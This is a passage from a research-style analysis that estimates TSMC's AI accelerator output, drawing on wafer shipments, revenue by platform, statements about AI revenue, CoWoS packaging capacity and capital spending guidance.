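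### Checking the result against total shipments

TSMC's count of all the wafers it ships can be used to check the leading-edge estimate. Subtracting the estimated leading-edge wafers from the total leaves the number made on older processes, and dividing the remaining revenue by that number gives their average price. If that price is absurdly high or low, the leading-edge estimate must be wrong.

The second quarter of 2026 is a good test because the accounts give exact revenue by node. TSMC shipped 4.336 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers that quarter. Nodes at 7 nm and above brought in NT$371.1 billion, or $11.74 billion.

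| Prices assumed for 3 nm, 5 nm and 2 nm | Leading-edge wafers | Wafers left over | Implied average price of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17,000, $16,000 and $22,000 | 1.34 million | 3.00 million | $3,910 |
| $20,000, $17,500 and $30,000 | 1.17 million | 3.16 million | $3,710 |
| $22,000, $19,000 and $30,000 | 1.08 million | 3.26 million | $3,600 |

The middle row is plausible. The leftover wafers include 7 nm wafers, which cost much more than the others. If a 7 nm wafer costs about $10,000 (a rough guess), TSMC sold 386,000 of them, and the other 2.78 million wafers cost an average of $2,840. Those wafers use processes ranging from 16 nm to ones several decades old, and a few thousand dollars per wafer is a normal price for them.

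The other two rows are also plausible. Leading-edge wafers made up 65% of wafer revenue but only about 27% of wafers, so a large error in their number changes the number of older wafers only slightly. From the top row to the bottom one, the leading-edge count falls by 19% but the implied price of older wafers falls by only 8%, which is too little to rule out any row because nobody outside TSMC knows that price that precisely.

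If an analyst runs the equation backwards, knowing only that older wafers cost between $3,000 and $4,500 on average, the number of leading-edge wafers could be anywhere from 0.4 million to 1.7 million. Epoch AI's price ranges are far narrower than that. An analyst can use the shipment count to catch a large error, such as a price that is wrong by a factor of two or three, but not to tell whether a wafer costs $20,000 or $22,000.

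It does not detect price rises either. With Epoch AI's medians, the implied price of the older wafers was $3,560 in the second quarter of 2025 and $3,710 a year later, a rise of 4%. If TSMC had raised its 3 nm and 5 nm prices by 10% over that year, the later figure would be $3,600, a rise of 1%, which is also possible.

Quarter-to-quarter changes are slightly more encouraging. Total shipments rose by 162,000 wafers from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. At fixed prices, estimated leading-edge shipments rose by 149,000 wafers, which leaves shipments of older wafers almost unchanged. This is consistent with the July call, on which TSMC's chief executive described demand for most mature chips as not very strong (LSEG's transcript).

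If older wafers still cost $3,710 on average in the third quarter, the same method and central estimates imply total shipments of about 4.68 million wafers, 8% more than in the second quarter. If 3 nm and 5 nm prices were 10% higher, the total would be about 4.57 million. A reported figure near the lower number would be some evidence of price rises, though a 4% fall in the average price of older wafers would offset the difference.

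### What the node labels cover

TSMC's 5 nm figures include its 4 nm processes and cover both AMD's MI300 and Nvidia's Blackwell, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Epoch AI lists a median wafer price of $18,500 for 4 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm, but it divides the whole family's revenue by the lower price. If every wafer in the family were 4 nm, the estimate for the third quarter of 2026 would be 598,000 wafers instead of 632,000. The true mix is somewhere in between, so this again overcounts wafers, by up to 5%. The 3 nm label has a similar problem, since it covers N3, N3E and N3P but Epoch AI gives only one price for all three.

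On its July call, TSMC described converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to support 3 nm, along with "flexible capacity support among N7, N5, and N3 nodes" (LSEG). It repeated both points in October. These changes probably don't cause revenue to be reported under the wrong node, because customers pay for the node they order, whichever machines TSMC uses. The revenue formula should still work.

Sharing equipment between nodes distorts estimates based on factories more than those based on revenue. An analyst who adds up the fabs that TSMC built for 3 nm will miss the wafers made partly on 5 nm and 7 nm equipment, and will overstate what the 5 nm fabs can still produce. Last year's output at a node is also a poor guide to its capacity this year. TSMC can shift capacity to whichever node is in shortest supply, as far as the machines allow, so 5 nm output may fall because customers wanted more 3 nm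 wafers rather than fewer chips.

For AI chips, tracking 3 nm and 5 nm together is therefore safer, since accelerators use both. If prices stayed fixed, the two nodes produced about 1.02 million wafers in the first quarter of 2026, 1.14 million in the second and 1.28 million in the third. If prices instead rose 10% from the first quarter by the third quarter, output in that quarter would be 1.17 million, and a little under half of the apparent growth since the first quarter would disappear.

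## Separating AI chips from other high-performance computing revenue

TSMC's HPC platform, which brought in 68% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, combines AI accelerators with many other chips. For example, it includes both Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which are AI accelerators, and its gaming graphics chips, which are not.

According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), HPC made up 58% of the company's $122 billion in 2025 revenue, and AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of the total. If that means 17% to 19%, accelerators brought in $21 billion to $23 billion of HPC's $71 billion, so treating all HPC revenue as AI accelerator revenue would overstate the accelerator figure about threefold.

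HPC also excludes some AI-related revenue. TSMC counts a phone processor under smartphones even if it runs AI models. On the July 2026 call, chief executive C.C. Wei said that power-management chips were in short supply because AI data centres need so many of them (LSEG's transcript). TSMC makes those chips with old processes such as 90 nm, and Wei did not say which platform they belong to.

### The HPC trend in dollars

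The table below converts each platform's share of revenue to US dollars. The shares for the third quarter of 2025 come from TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). Those for the first quarter of 2026 are estimates, worked back from the second-quarter figures and the growth rates TSMC gave in July. HPC revenue for the second quarter of 2026 comes from TSMC's accounts, where the share is slightly below the 66% TSMC gave on the July call.

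| Quarter | Net revenue | HPC share | HPC revenue | Smartphone share | Smartphone revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third of 2025 | $33.1 billion | 57% | $18.9 billion | 30% | $9.9 billion |
| Fourth of 2025 | $33.7 billion | 55% | $18.6 billion | 32% | $10.8 billion |
| First of 2026 | $35.9 billion | about 61% | $21.9 billion | about 26% | $9.3 billion |
| Second of 2026 | $40.2 billion | 66% (65.4% in the accounts) | $26.3 billion | 22% | $8.8 billion |
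| Third of 2026 | $46.7 billion | 68% | $31.8 billion | 21% | $9.8 billion |

HPC revenue rose 68% in a year, while phone revenue hardly changed. HPC accounted for about $12.9 billion of the $13.6 billion increase in TSMC's quarterly revenue.

HPC's share alone would not show this, because it also rises when phone sales are weak. If phone revenue had grown by 41% over the year, as TSMC's total revenue did, the same $31.8 billion of HPC revenue would have been only about 62% of the total. Roughly half of the 11-point rise in HPC's share therefore came from flat phone revenue.

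Weak phone sales contributed much less to the rise in HPC's share of revenue between the first and second quarters of 2026. Nearly all of that rise came from 20% growth in HPC revenue. Phone revenue fell by 4%, but if it had stayed level, HPC's share would still have reached almost 65%.

In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC reported that HPC revenue grew 4% from the previous quarter, but the US dollar figures in the table show a slight fall. The 4% only makes sense in Taiwan dollars, which weakened that quarter. In US dollars, HPC revenue was roughly flat, and its share of total revenue fell because phone revenue rose. AI chips made up less than a third of HPC revenue, so their sales could have grown or shrunk that quarter without changing the HPC figures much.

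### What TSMC has said about AI revenue

TSMC does not list AI revenue in its accounts. It has given AI's share of revenue only on earnings calls, mostly in words rather than exact figures, and it has changed what it counts as AI revenue.

| Call | What TSMC counted | Share of revenue | Forecast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Server AI processors: CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators that perform training and inference | About 6% | Close to 50% a year for five years |
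| April 2024 | The same, without networking chips or AI in phones and other devices | Low teens expected for 2024 | 50% a year for five years |
| October 2024 | Server AI processors | Mid-teens expected for 2024 | No new rate |
| January 2025 | AI accelerators: AI GPUs, custom AI chips and HBM controllers for training and inference in data centres | Close to mid-teens for 2024 | Mid-40s per cent a year, 2024–2029 |
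| October 2025 | AI accelerators | No new share | A little above the mid-40s |
| January 2026 | AI accelerators | High teens for 2025 | Mid-to-high 50s per cent a year, 2024–2029 |
| July 2026 | AI accelerators, with CPUs for AI agents described as additional | No new share | Higher than before, no number |
| October 2026 | AI accelerators, without server CPUs | No new share | Probably higher than January's rate, no number |

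The October 2025 forecast comes from VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, a digest of that quarter's call.

The main change came in January 2025, when TSMC removed CPUs from the category and added HBM controllers. "HBM controller" most likely refers to the logic die at the bottom of an HBM stack, which manages the memory dies above it. TSMC can earn revenue from that die even when it doesn't make the memory. The new category therefore includes a little revenue that doesn't come from GPUs or custom AI chips.

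The new definition seems to have made little difference at first. In October 2024, TSMC forecast that AI's share of revenue for the year would be in the mid-teens under the old definition. Three months later, it reported a similar share under the new definition. CPUs were therefore probably a small part of the old category, though this evidence is weak because both figures were vague and the first was a forecast.

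#### The shares in dollars

TSMC's total revenue is exact, so nearly all the uncertainty in AI revenue comes from words such as "high-teens".

| Year | Net revenue | AI share, read as | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $69 billion | 6% | $4 billion |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 13–15% | $11.7–13.5 billion |
| 2025 | $122 billion | 17–19% | $20.7–23.2 billion |

The 2023 figure assumes that the share TSMC gave in July applied to the whole year. That seems about right, because TSMC later said that AI revenue more than tripled in 2024.

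Based on these ranges, AI revenue grew by between 53% and 98% in 2025. TSMC forecast in January 2025 that it would double, so growth probably fell short of the forecast, though by how much is unclear.

AI accelerators provided less than half of HPC's growth in 2025. HPC revenue grew 48% in Taiwan dollars, or about 53% in US dollars, from roughly $46 billion to $71 billion. Accelerators contributed $7 billion to $12 billion of that increase. At the midpoints of the ranges, the rest of HPC grew about 45%, from $34 billion to $49 billion. Some of this growth probably came from networking chips and CPUs for AI data centres, which TSMC doesn't count as AI accelerators, and some from higher prices.

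#### The growth forecasts

TSMC's forecasts are compound annual growth rates, so they describe average growth over the whole period, not growth in any single year. Small differences in the rate compound over five years. Starting from $12.6 billion in 2024, growth of 45% a year leads to $81 billion in 2029, while 55% to 58% leads to $113 billion to $124 billion. The January 2026 increase in the forecast therefore raised implied 2029 revenue by roughly 40% to 50%.

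TSMC also forecast in January that its total revenue would grow by almost 25% a year over the same period, to about $275 billion. Together, the two forecasts imply that AI accelerators will make up 41% to 45% of revenue in 2029, up from a percentage in the high teens in 2025.

### The July and October 2026 calls

Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked in July whether TSMC was ready to update its growth forecast for AI chips. Jeff Su, TSMC's director of investor relations, restated the question and also asked how TSMC defines an AI accelerator and whether that includes AI agents. Wei did not address the definition. He said TSMC could not answer the growth question because the figure kept increasing, and offered "not a number, but it's stronger and stronger and stronger" (LSEG).

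Later in the same call, Laura Chen of Citigroup asked about the growth of GPUs, accelerators and CPUs. Wei said he could not give a specific number, but that these chips all use the same kind of leading-edge technology and that TSMC works with customers to balance its wafer supply among CPUs, GPUs and XPUs (custom accelerators).

AI agents carry out tasks by running code and using other software. Much of that work runs on CPUs, even when the AI model runs on a GPU. Wei said this was creating demand for more silicon "in addition to AI accelerators", and that almost all the companies designing such CPUs were TSMC customers.

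Chen asked about the growth rate again in October. Wei replied that it "probably will be higher" than January's estimate, which he said excludes server CPUs (EconoTimes, *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins*, 2026). In his prepared remarks, Wei had listed networking chips as another growing source of demand, separate from accelerators and CPUs (张's Chinese transcript).

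On the October call, TSMC therefore settled whether server CPUs count but gave no new figure for AI revenue, so its latest was still the high-teens share for 2025.

### Estimating AI revenue for 2026

The simplest way to estimate 2026 is to apply the January growth rate to the 2025 figure:

1. Multiply 2025 revenue of $122 billion by 17% to 19%, which gives AI revenue of $20.7 to 23.2 billion.
2. Multiply that by 1.55 to 1.58, for growth of 55% to 58%. The result is $32 to 37 billion.
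3. Divide by TSMC's expected revenue for 2026. Growth of 44%, the forecast in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), gives about $176 billion, so AI's share would be 18% to 21%.

This estimate is probably too low. If HPC's share stays at 68% in the fourth quarter, HPC revenue for 2026 will be about $116 billion, 64% more than in 2025. The estimate would then mean that AI accelerator revenue grew more slowly than HPC revenue as a whole, in a year when Wei repeatedly said that AI demand was getting stronger.

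The rest of HPC would also have had to grow by about 68%, from $49 billion to $82 billion. That is hard to believe, because the rest of HPC includes chips for PCs and consoles, and Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets. Networking chips and CPUs for AI agents would have had to make up for that weakness and add more than $30 billion.

A more informative approach is to start from HPC revenue and calculate how fast the non-accelerator part grew. The table uses 18% as AI's share of revenue in 2025 and $116 billion as HPC revenue in 2026.

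| Growth in the rest of HPC, 2026 | Revenue from the rest of HPC | AI accelerator revenue | Growth in AI accelerator revenue | AI share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $49 billion | $67 billion | 207% | 38% |
| 20% | $59 billion | $58 billion | 162% | 33% |
| 45%, as in 2025 | $71 billion | $45 billion | 107% | 26% |
| 68% | $82 billion | $34 billion | 55–58% | 20% |

If the rest of HPC grows as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025, AI accelerators will bring in about $45 billion, twice as much as the year before. A range of $35 billion to $55 billion seems reasonable. Revenue near $67 billion would require no growth in combined revenue from all other HPC chips, which doesn't fit what Wei said about CPUs and networking.

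TSMC's revisions to its total revenue forecast support a figure in the middle of that range. In January, TSMC expected revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026, and by October it expected 44%, a difference of about $17 billion. If accelerators accounted for half of the extra revenue and had otherwise grown at the January rate, they would bring in $43 billion. If they accounted for all of it, they would bring in $51 billion.

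An estimate of $45 billion would also explain why Wei thought the five-year forecast was too low. AI accelerator revenue would need to grow from $45 billion by only 35% to 40% a year until 2029 to match the forecast.

These figures probably include packaging revenue, because TSMC gives AI's share as a percentage of total revenue. If so, dividing them by a wafer price would overestimate the number of wafers.

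#### CPUs and networking chips make the estimate weaker

Each 10-percentage-point error in the assumed growth of other HPC chips changes the 2026 estimate for accelerators by about $5 billion. The estimate was easier when most of those other chips went into PCs and consoles, because outsiders could check chip sales against sales of the finished machines. But networking chips and CPUs for AI agents go into the same data centres as accelerators, often for the same buyers, so data-centre spending does not show how much went to each kind of chip.

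TSMC can also move wafers between CPUs and accelerators. If it gives a customer more CPU wafers and fewer GPU wafers, it will make fewer accelerators, but its HPC revenue and its revenue at that node may hardly change. Wei's remark about balancing CPUs, GPUs and XPUs suggests that TSMC was making such decisions in 2026.

Some products fall only partly within TSMC's AI accelerator category. Nvidia's GB200, for example, combines two Blackwell GPUs with a Grace CPU. Going by the January 2025 definition, TSMC counts the GPUs as AI accelerators but not the CPU, although the customer buys them as one product. Excluding CPUs helps with counting accelerators but is less helpful for measuring everything AI companies spend on chips, and the gap between accelerator revenue and total chip spending will grow if agents need more CPUs for each GPU.

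### Why TSMC does not publish more

TSMC may be withholding separate revenue figures for GPUs and custom AI chips to protect its customers. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs in AI data centres, so a GPU figure would come close to revealing how much Nvidia spends at TSMC. A few companies, including Google, account for most of the custom accelerators. Separate figures would show them and Nvidia how much of TSMC's scarce capacity their rivals had secured.

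This is a good explanation for why TSMC refused to split GPUs from custom chips, but a poor one for why it refused to update AI's growth rate. TSMC had given an overall share and growth rate for AI only six months earlier, when it had many of the same customers. Wei also said in July that there were many new players in the AI industry, and a total covering more customers reveals less about each of them. TSMC already publishes smartphone revenue to the nearest NT$1,000, even though Apple probably accounts for a large part of it. Wei did not mention confidentiality in answering either question in July.

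TSMC may instead find it hard to define an AI chip. It had already changed its definition once, before AI agents increased demand for CPUs, and Su himself raised the question of what counts as an AI chip in July. TSMC faced a similar problem in October 2025, when it declined to say how much of its output goes into each gigawatt of data-centre capacity, because an AI system now uses many chips together (VectorShift).

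The shifting category only partly explains why TSMC did not publish a figure. Wei said in October that the measure excludes server CPUs, so TSMC still had a working definition and could have published a matching number. Unclear boundaries would better explain why TSMC has never given a figure for all AI-related chips, including CPUs and networking.

TSMC may have left out the growth rate for a simpler reason. Wei explained that the number kept rising, and in October he said that customers were still asking for more and that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC also tends to make these updates in January. In October 2025, it said only that growth was a little above its forecast and promised an update in January, which it then gave.

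If TSMC keeps to that pattern, it will report AI's share of 2026 revenue in January 2027. A share in the mid-20s would fit accelerator revenue of about $45 billion. A share close to 20% would mean that accelerator revenue grew at roughly the January rate and that revenue from other HPC chips grew much faster than now seems likely.

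## Estimating packaging capacity from what TSMC says about CoWoS

Wafer counts give only a loose upper bound on accelerator output, because most leading-edge wafers become other chips. CoWoS capacity should give a closer bound, but TSMC doesn't publish it. The company gives growth rates and describes capacity with words such as "tight", so outsiders have to estimate the figure themselves.

### How CoWoS works

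An interposer is the thin wiring layer under an accelerator's logic dies and HBM stacks. It holds thousands of very fine connections, far more than a circuit board could. TSMC builds many interposers at once on a 300 mm wafer and cuts the wafer into separate modules only after attaching the dies and memory. The industry therefore measures CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, counting these interposer wafers rather than the wafers on which processors are made.

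The main CoWoS variants differ in the interposer, according to TSMC's annual report for 2025. CoWoS-S uses a silicon interposer. CoWoS-L mostly uses layers of metal wiring, with small silicon bridges embedded where the dies need the densest connections, which makes larger packages practical. CoWoS-R has the wiring layers without the bridges. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs, Google's TPUs, AMD's accelerators and Amazon's Trainium as CoWoS-S products, and Nvidia's Blackwell as the first chip to use CoWoS-L. Epoch assumes TSMC charges about $12,000 per wafer for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L.

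A logic die designed for CoWoS is useless without that packaging, which connects it to its memory. If TSMC makes enough dies for two million accelerators but can package only one million, customers get one million accelerators and a stock of unpackaged dies. Customers can't quickly switch to another packaging method, because designers lay out a chip for a particular package. Packaging failures tighten the limit slightly, because the logic dies and memory in a failed package are usually lost.

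### What TSMC has said

TSMC's statements about CoWoS are scattered across earnings calls and its yearly technology symposium for customers. *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) covers the 2023 and May 2024 plans, and TechPowerUp covers the October 2024 comments. VectorShift summarises the October 2025 call, and StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* covers the January 2026 call. The May 2026 figures come from the Taipei Times, and the July remark comes from LSEG's transcript. Epoch AI quotes the "sold out" remark without a date, so the remark's place in the table is approximate.

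| Date | What TSMC said | Type of statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | It would more than double CoWoS capacity by the end of 2024 | Growth rate |
| May 2024 | It would expand capacity by 60% a year through 2026 | Growth rate |
| October 2024 | Demand far exceeded supply, even with capacity doubling in both 2024 and 2025 | Growth rate and adjective |
| About 2024–2025 | CoWoS was "sold out through 2025 and into 2026" | Adjective |
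| October 2025 | Capacity was very tight, with no figure for 2026 | Adjective |
| January 2026 | Advanced packaging was slightly over 10% of 2025 revenue and would be in the low teens in 2026 | Level, in money |
| May 2026 | Capacity would grow by 90% a year from 2022 to 2027, and yield had reached 98% | Growth rate, and a level for yield |
| July 2026 | Packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth" | Adjective |

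To count packages, an outsider needs a level, such as wafers per month. The table has only two levels, a share of revenue and a yield, and neither gives capacity. TSMC's capital budget doesn't help much because it combines packaging with testing and mask making.

TSMC's adjectives for capacity, such as "tight," describe the gap between supply and demand, so they can stay the same while supply grows quickly. TSMC called capacity tight in both October 2025 and July 2026, although it had probably increased capacity by at least a third in between. Demand is also hard to measure. Wei said in July that customers' forecasts are honest but add up to too much.

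Wei's July remark is more informative than the earlier ones because it means customers would have sold more chips if TSMC had packaged more. But packaging wasn't necessarily the only limit. On the same call, Wei described a very big gap between demand and supply when an analyst asked about 3 nm and newer processes, and in January TSMC had called its wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI (StatementDog). If wafers or memory run short, accelerator output can be well below what packaging would allow.

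### A growth rate without a starting point

Growth of 90% a year for five years multiplies capacity by 1.9⁵, or about 25, whatever the starting level, so the growth rate alone is not enough to estimate capacity. If TSMC could process 5,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2022, it would reach 124,000 in 2027, or 198,000 if it started with 8,000.

The rate is also uncertain. TrendForce reported from the same symposium that CoWoS capacity would grow by "more than 80%" a year over the same period. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) gives 80% for CoWoS and 90% for SoIC, TSMC's method for stacking chips. The Taipei Times may have reported the SoIC rate as the CoWoS rate, though its 90% is also consistent with TrendForce's "more than 80%".

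Over five years, capacity grows by a factor of 19 at 80% a year and by a factor of 25 at 90%, so the higher rate gives 31% more capacity in 2027 from the same start. It is also unclear whether TSMC compares capacity at the end of each year or the average over each year, and the two can differ widely when capacity is growing this fast.

### Where the level comes from

Epoch AI takes its levels from reports by SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes. The last two columns below are calculated from the midpoint of each range.

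| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Middle of range | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 87% |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 100,000 | 43% |

Reports like these mostly start with TSMC's suppliers. An equipment maker knows how many machines TSMC has ordered, and analysts can estimate how many wafers those machines will process. TechSpot, for example, described TSMC returning to its equipment suppliers to plan more capacity for 2026, and named GPTC and Scientech as likely suppliers. Orders are evidence of expansion, but TSMC can delay a machine or install it for another purpose. KGI (2026), a brokerage, expected TSMC to move part of a factory planned for SoIC to CoWoS.

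Trade outlets also repeat each other, so several reports of the same number may share one source. For example, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) repeated a figure of 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 from Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper.

Analysts' forecasts have been rough. In late 2024, TrendForce forecast 90,000 for 2026, while TechSpot reported a forecast of 140,000 to 150,000. TechPowerUp reported a forecast of 80,000 for 2025, which is 7% above the top of the range Epoch AI later used for the end of that year and 23% above the bottom. The figures for past years are probably better, since analysts have had time to compare them with actual chip sales, but TSMC has confirmed none of them.

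To estimate a year's capacity from year-end levels, Epoch AI assumes that monthly capacity rises in a straight line between them, then adds up the months. For 2025, the average of 37,500 and 70,000 is 53,750 wafers a month, or 645,000 for the year.

### Newer figures for 2026

Several later reports put 2026 capacity above Epoch AI's range. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from 100,000 wafers a month to between 120,000 and 130,000, according to Tiger Brokers' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. In June, TrendForce (2026) relayed an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000. Borecraft expected AP8, a plant converted from a display factory, to exceed 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026.

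TSMC's growth rate is a weak test of these numbers because it runs to 2027, so using it requires a forecast. KGI raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000 wafers a month. Dividing 170,000 by a growth multiple of 19 or 25 implies that TSMC had a capacity of about 9,000 or 7,000 in 2022. Capacity would have had to grow by about 60% or 110% to reach 14,500 by the end of 2023, and both are believable. The test could detect an error of a factor of three, but it can't distinguish between 100,000 and 130,000 for 2026.

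KGI's forecast slightly supports the higher figure. Going from 100,000 to 170,000 would require 70% growth in 2027, after only 43% in 2026, while starting from 130,000 would require 31%. The slower growth is easier to believe because KGI described shortages of land, trained staff and cleanrooms, and expected most of the 2027 expansion in the second half of the year.

A better test uses non-wafer revenue from TSMC's accounts, which includes packaging. This revenue rose from about $4.45 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $6.22 billion a year later, an increase of about $1.8 billion. The table shows how much of that increase the extra CoWoS capacity would account for at Epoch AI's prices if TSMC had used all the extra capacity.

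| Capacity assumed for the end of 2026 | Extra CoWoS wafers, second quarter of 2026 against 2025 | Extra revenue at $12,000 | Extra revenue at $17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 a month | 95,000 | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 130,000 a month | 128,000 | $1.5 billion | $2.2 billion |

Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, so most of the extra wafers were probably closer to $17,000. At that price, a linear rise towards 130,000 would need more than the whole increase in non-wafer revenue, leaving nothing for growth in testing, masks or other packaging. A rise towards 100,000 would fit within that increase. This suggests that TSMC's capacity wasn't far above Epoch AI's line by the middle of 2026, but it doesn't rule out the higher figure, because the prices are only estimates and some capacity may have been idle.

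Both figures could be right if TSMC added most of the new capacity late in the year, which would match Borecraft's timing for AP8. The year-end level for 2026 is a forecast.

### A ceiling for 2026

The table adds up the monthly capacity, starting from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and rising in a straight line.

| Quarter of 2026 | Thousands of wafers, reaching 100,000 a month | Thousands of wafers, reaching 130,000 a month |
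|---|---|---|
| First | 221 | 232 |
| Second | 244 | 278 |
| Third | 266 | 322 |
| Fourth | 289 | 368 |
| Whole year | 1,020 | 1,200 |

The estimate depends on assuming that capacity grows in a straight line. If capacity instead stayed at 70,000 wafers a month until the end of June and then climbed to 130,000 by December, the total would be 1.02 million wafers, the same as in the lower case, so 1.02 million is a reasonable central figure.

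To turn wafers into accelerators, the calculation is:

accelerators = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Nvidia's B300, the later version of Blackwell, is a useful example because it made up a large part of Nvidia's output in late 2025. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes how many B300 packages fit on a wafer, but the number can be worked out from the size of the interposer.

1. Chip makers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 858 mm². TSMC has made CoWoS-L interposers of 3.5 reticles since 2024, and the B300's is about that size, so its area is roughly 3,000 mm².
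2. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 23 interposers if none of it went to waste. But rectangles don't fill a circle, and about 16 whole ones fit.
3. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of CoWoS-S packages work, and somewhat fewer for CoWoS-L. TSMC's figure of 98% covers CoWoS in general. At 95%, each wafer yields 15.2 good packages.
4. Multiplying 1.02 million wafers by 15.2 gives 15.5 million B300s.

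With 1.2 million wafers, the ceiling is 18.2 million packages. The lowest and highest year-end capacity levels in these reports give ceilings of 14.1 million and 19.6 million. One package more or less per wafer changes the central estimate by about a million, and a yield of 98% instead of 95% adds half a million. Capacity is therefore the largest source of error here, as wafer price was in the estimate of logic wafers.

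The calculated figure of 15.5 million B300s is the number TSMC could have packaged if every CoWoS wafer had gone to that chip and every production line had been full, not the number it did package. Epoch AI assumes about eight weeks between packaging and sale, so capacity in 2026 corresponds to accelerators sold from roughly March 2026 to February 2027.

Sales of a single chip can fall far below the ceiling set by CoWoS capacity, even during a shortage. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia sold about 888,000 B200s and B300s in the third quarter of 2025. At 15.2 packages per wafer, they needed about 58,000 CoWoS wafers, while TSMC had capacity for about 157,000 when it was packaging those chips. Other accelerators and unsold stock used much of the rest.

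### Larger packages, fewer accelerators

Designers keep adding logic dies and memory to each package, so fewer packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. The Taipei Times reported that a 5.5-reticle version with room for 12 HBM stacks had entered volume production in 2026. In October, Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and 14-reticle versions (张's Chinese transcript). The table applies the same geometry to each size, using 1.02 million wafers and a 95% yield.

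| Interposer size | Area | Whole interposers per wafer | Most packages in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 reticles | 3,000 mm² | 16 | 15.5 million |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,700 mm² | 10 | 9.7 million |
| 9.5 reticles | 8,200 mm² | 5 | 4.8 million |
| 14 reticles | 12,000 mm² | 3 | 2.9 million |

Moving from 3.5 to 5.5 reticles cuts the number of packages per wafer by more than a third. If a quarter of the 2026 wafers went to 5.5-reticle products, the ceiling would fall from 15.5 million to 14.1 million packages. TSMC could double its CoWoS capacity over a few years and still package fewer accelerators, although each would contain more silicon. Estimating total computing power therefore requires counting dies or chip area as well as packages.

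Large rectangles also waste more of a round wafer. Sixteen 3.5-reticle interposers cover 68% of a wafer, but three 14-reticle interposers cover only 51%. TSMC is working on a version of CoWoS called CoPoS that uses rectangular panels instead of wafers. On the April call, Wei said TSMC was building a pilot line and expected production "a couple of years later" (TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). Once panels are in use, wafers per month will no longer measure all of TSMC's packaging capacity.

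### What weakens the ceiling

Specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor can also package accelerators, and DIGITIMES reported in December 2025 that TSMC's rivals and partners had raised their capacity plans for 2026 too. In its June report, TrendForce estimated the new capacity at TSMC's packaging partners to be 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, which would bring the industry total close to 200,000.

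If the partners added 55,000 wafers of monthly capacity evenly over 2026, they could process another 330,000 wafers that year, enough for five million more B300s. That is nearly a third of TSMC's own ceiling. This may be an overestimate, because outside firms sometimes do only the last step, mounting a finished module on its substrate. Adding that capacity to TSMC's would count the same packages twice. The report doesn't separate complete packaging from partial work.

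Intel's EMIB-T method is another way around the limit, because it embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate and needs no interposer wafer. On the July call, Wei welcomed it as extra flexibility for customers that would help TSMC sell more logic wafers (LSEG). That is believable, since TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and can't package everything its customers want, though Wei had also said in April that TSMC would not "leave any business on the table". An accelerator with TSMC dies and Intel packaging would add to TSMC's 3 nm or 5 nm revenue without using any CoWoS capacity. TSMC gave no volumes for EMIB-T, so its effect on the 2026 total is unknown.

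Unused capacity, by contrast, lowers the estimate. New packaging lines need time to reach full output, and a shortage of memory or logic dies can leave them idle. The CoWoS variants also aren't fully interchangeable. Epoch AI cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply for Blackwell. A single total for CoWoS would have hidden both the spare capacity and the shortage. If TSMC used 90% of its capacity in 2026, the B300 ceiling would drop to 14 million.

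In June, TrendForce reported that investors expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. A month later, Wei said the packaging gap was getting bigger. Wei had seen customers' orders, so his account of demand deserves more weight than the investors' forecasts. But a company that wants customers to commit early has a reason to stress shortages, and neither statement shows how fully the packaging lines were being used.

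Accelerators take most CoWoS capacity, but some goes to other chips. Other high-performance processors can use the same method, and TSMC is developing a version for network switches that puts optical connections inside the package. Switches would compete with accelerators for the same production lines. Because AI data centres need both, strong AI demand could raise CoWoS output by more than it raises accelerator output.

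## Reading capital spending guidance as a forecast of capacity

TSMC's revenue and shipment figures describe chips it has already sold. The main figure it publishes about capacity it has yet to build is capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on land, factories and machines. Each January TSMC forecasts a range for the year's capex. It can revise the range on each quarterly call, when it also reports the previous quarter's spending.

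TSMC's capital spending guidance seems to be an early but imprecise sign of AI chip output. The company would not spend $60 billion on capacity it didn't expect to sell, but several years can pass before the spending produces wafers, and the amount of capacity a billion dollars buys varies.

### From money to wafers

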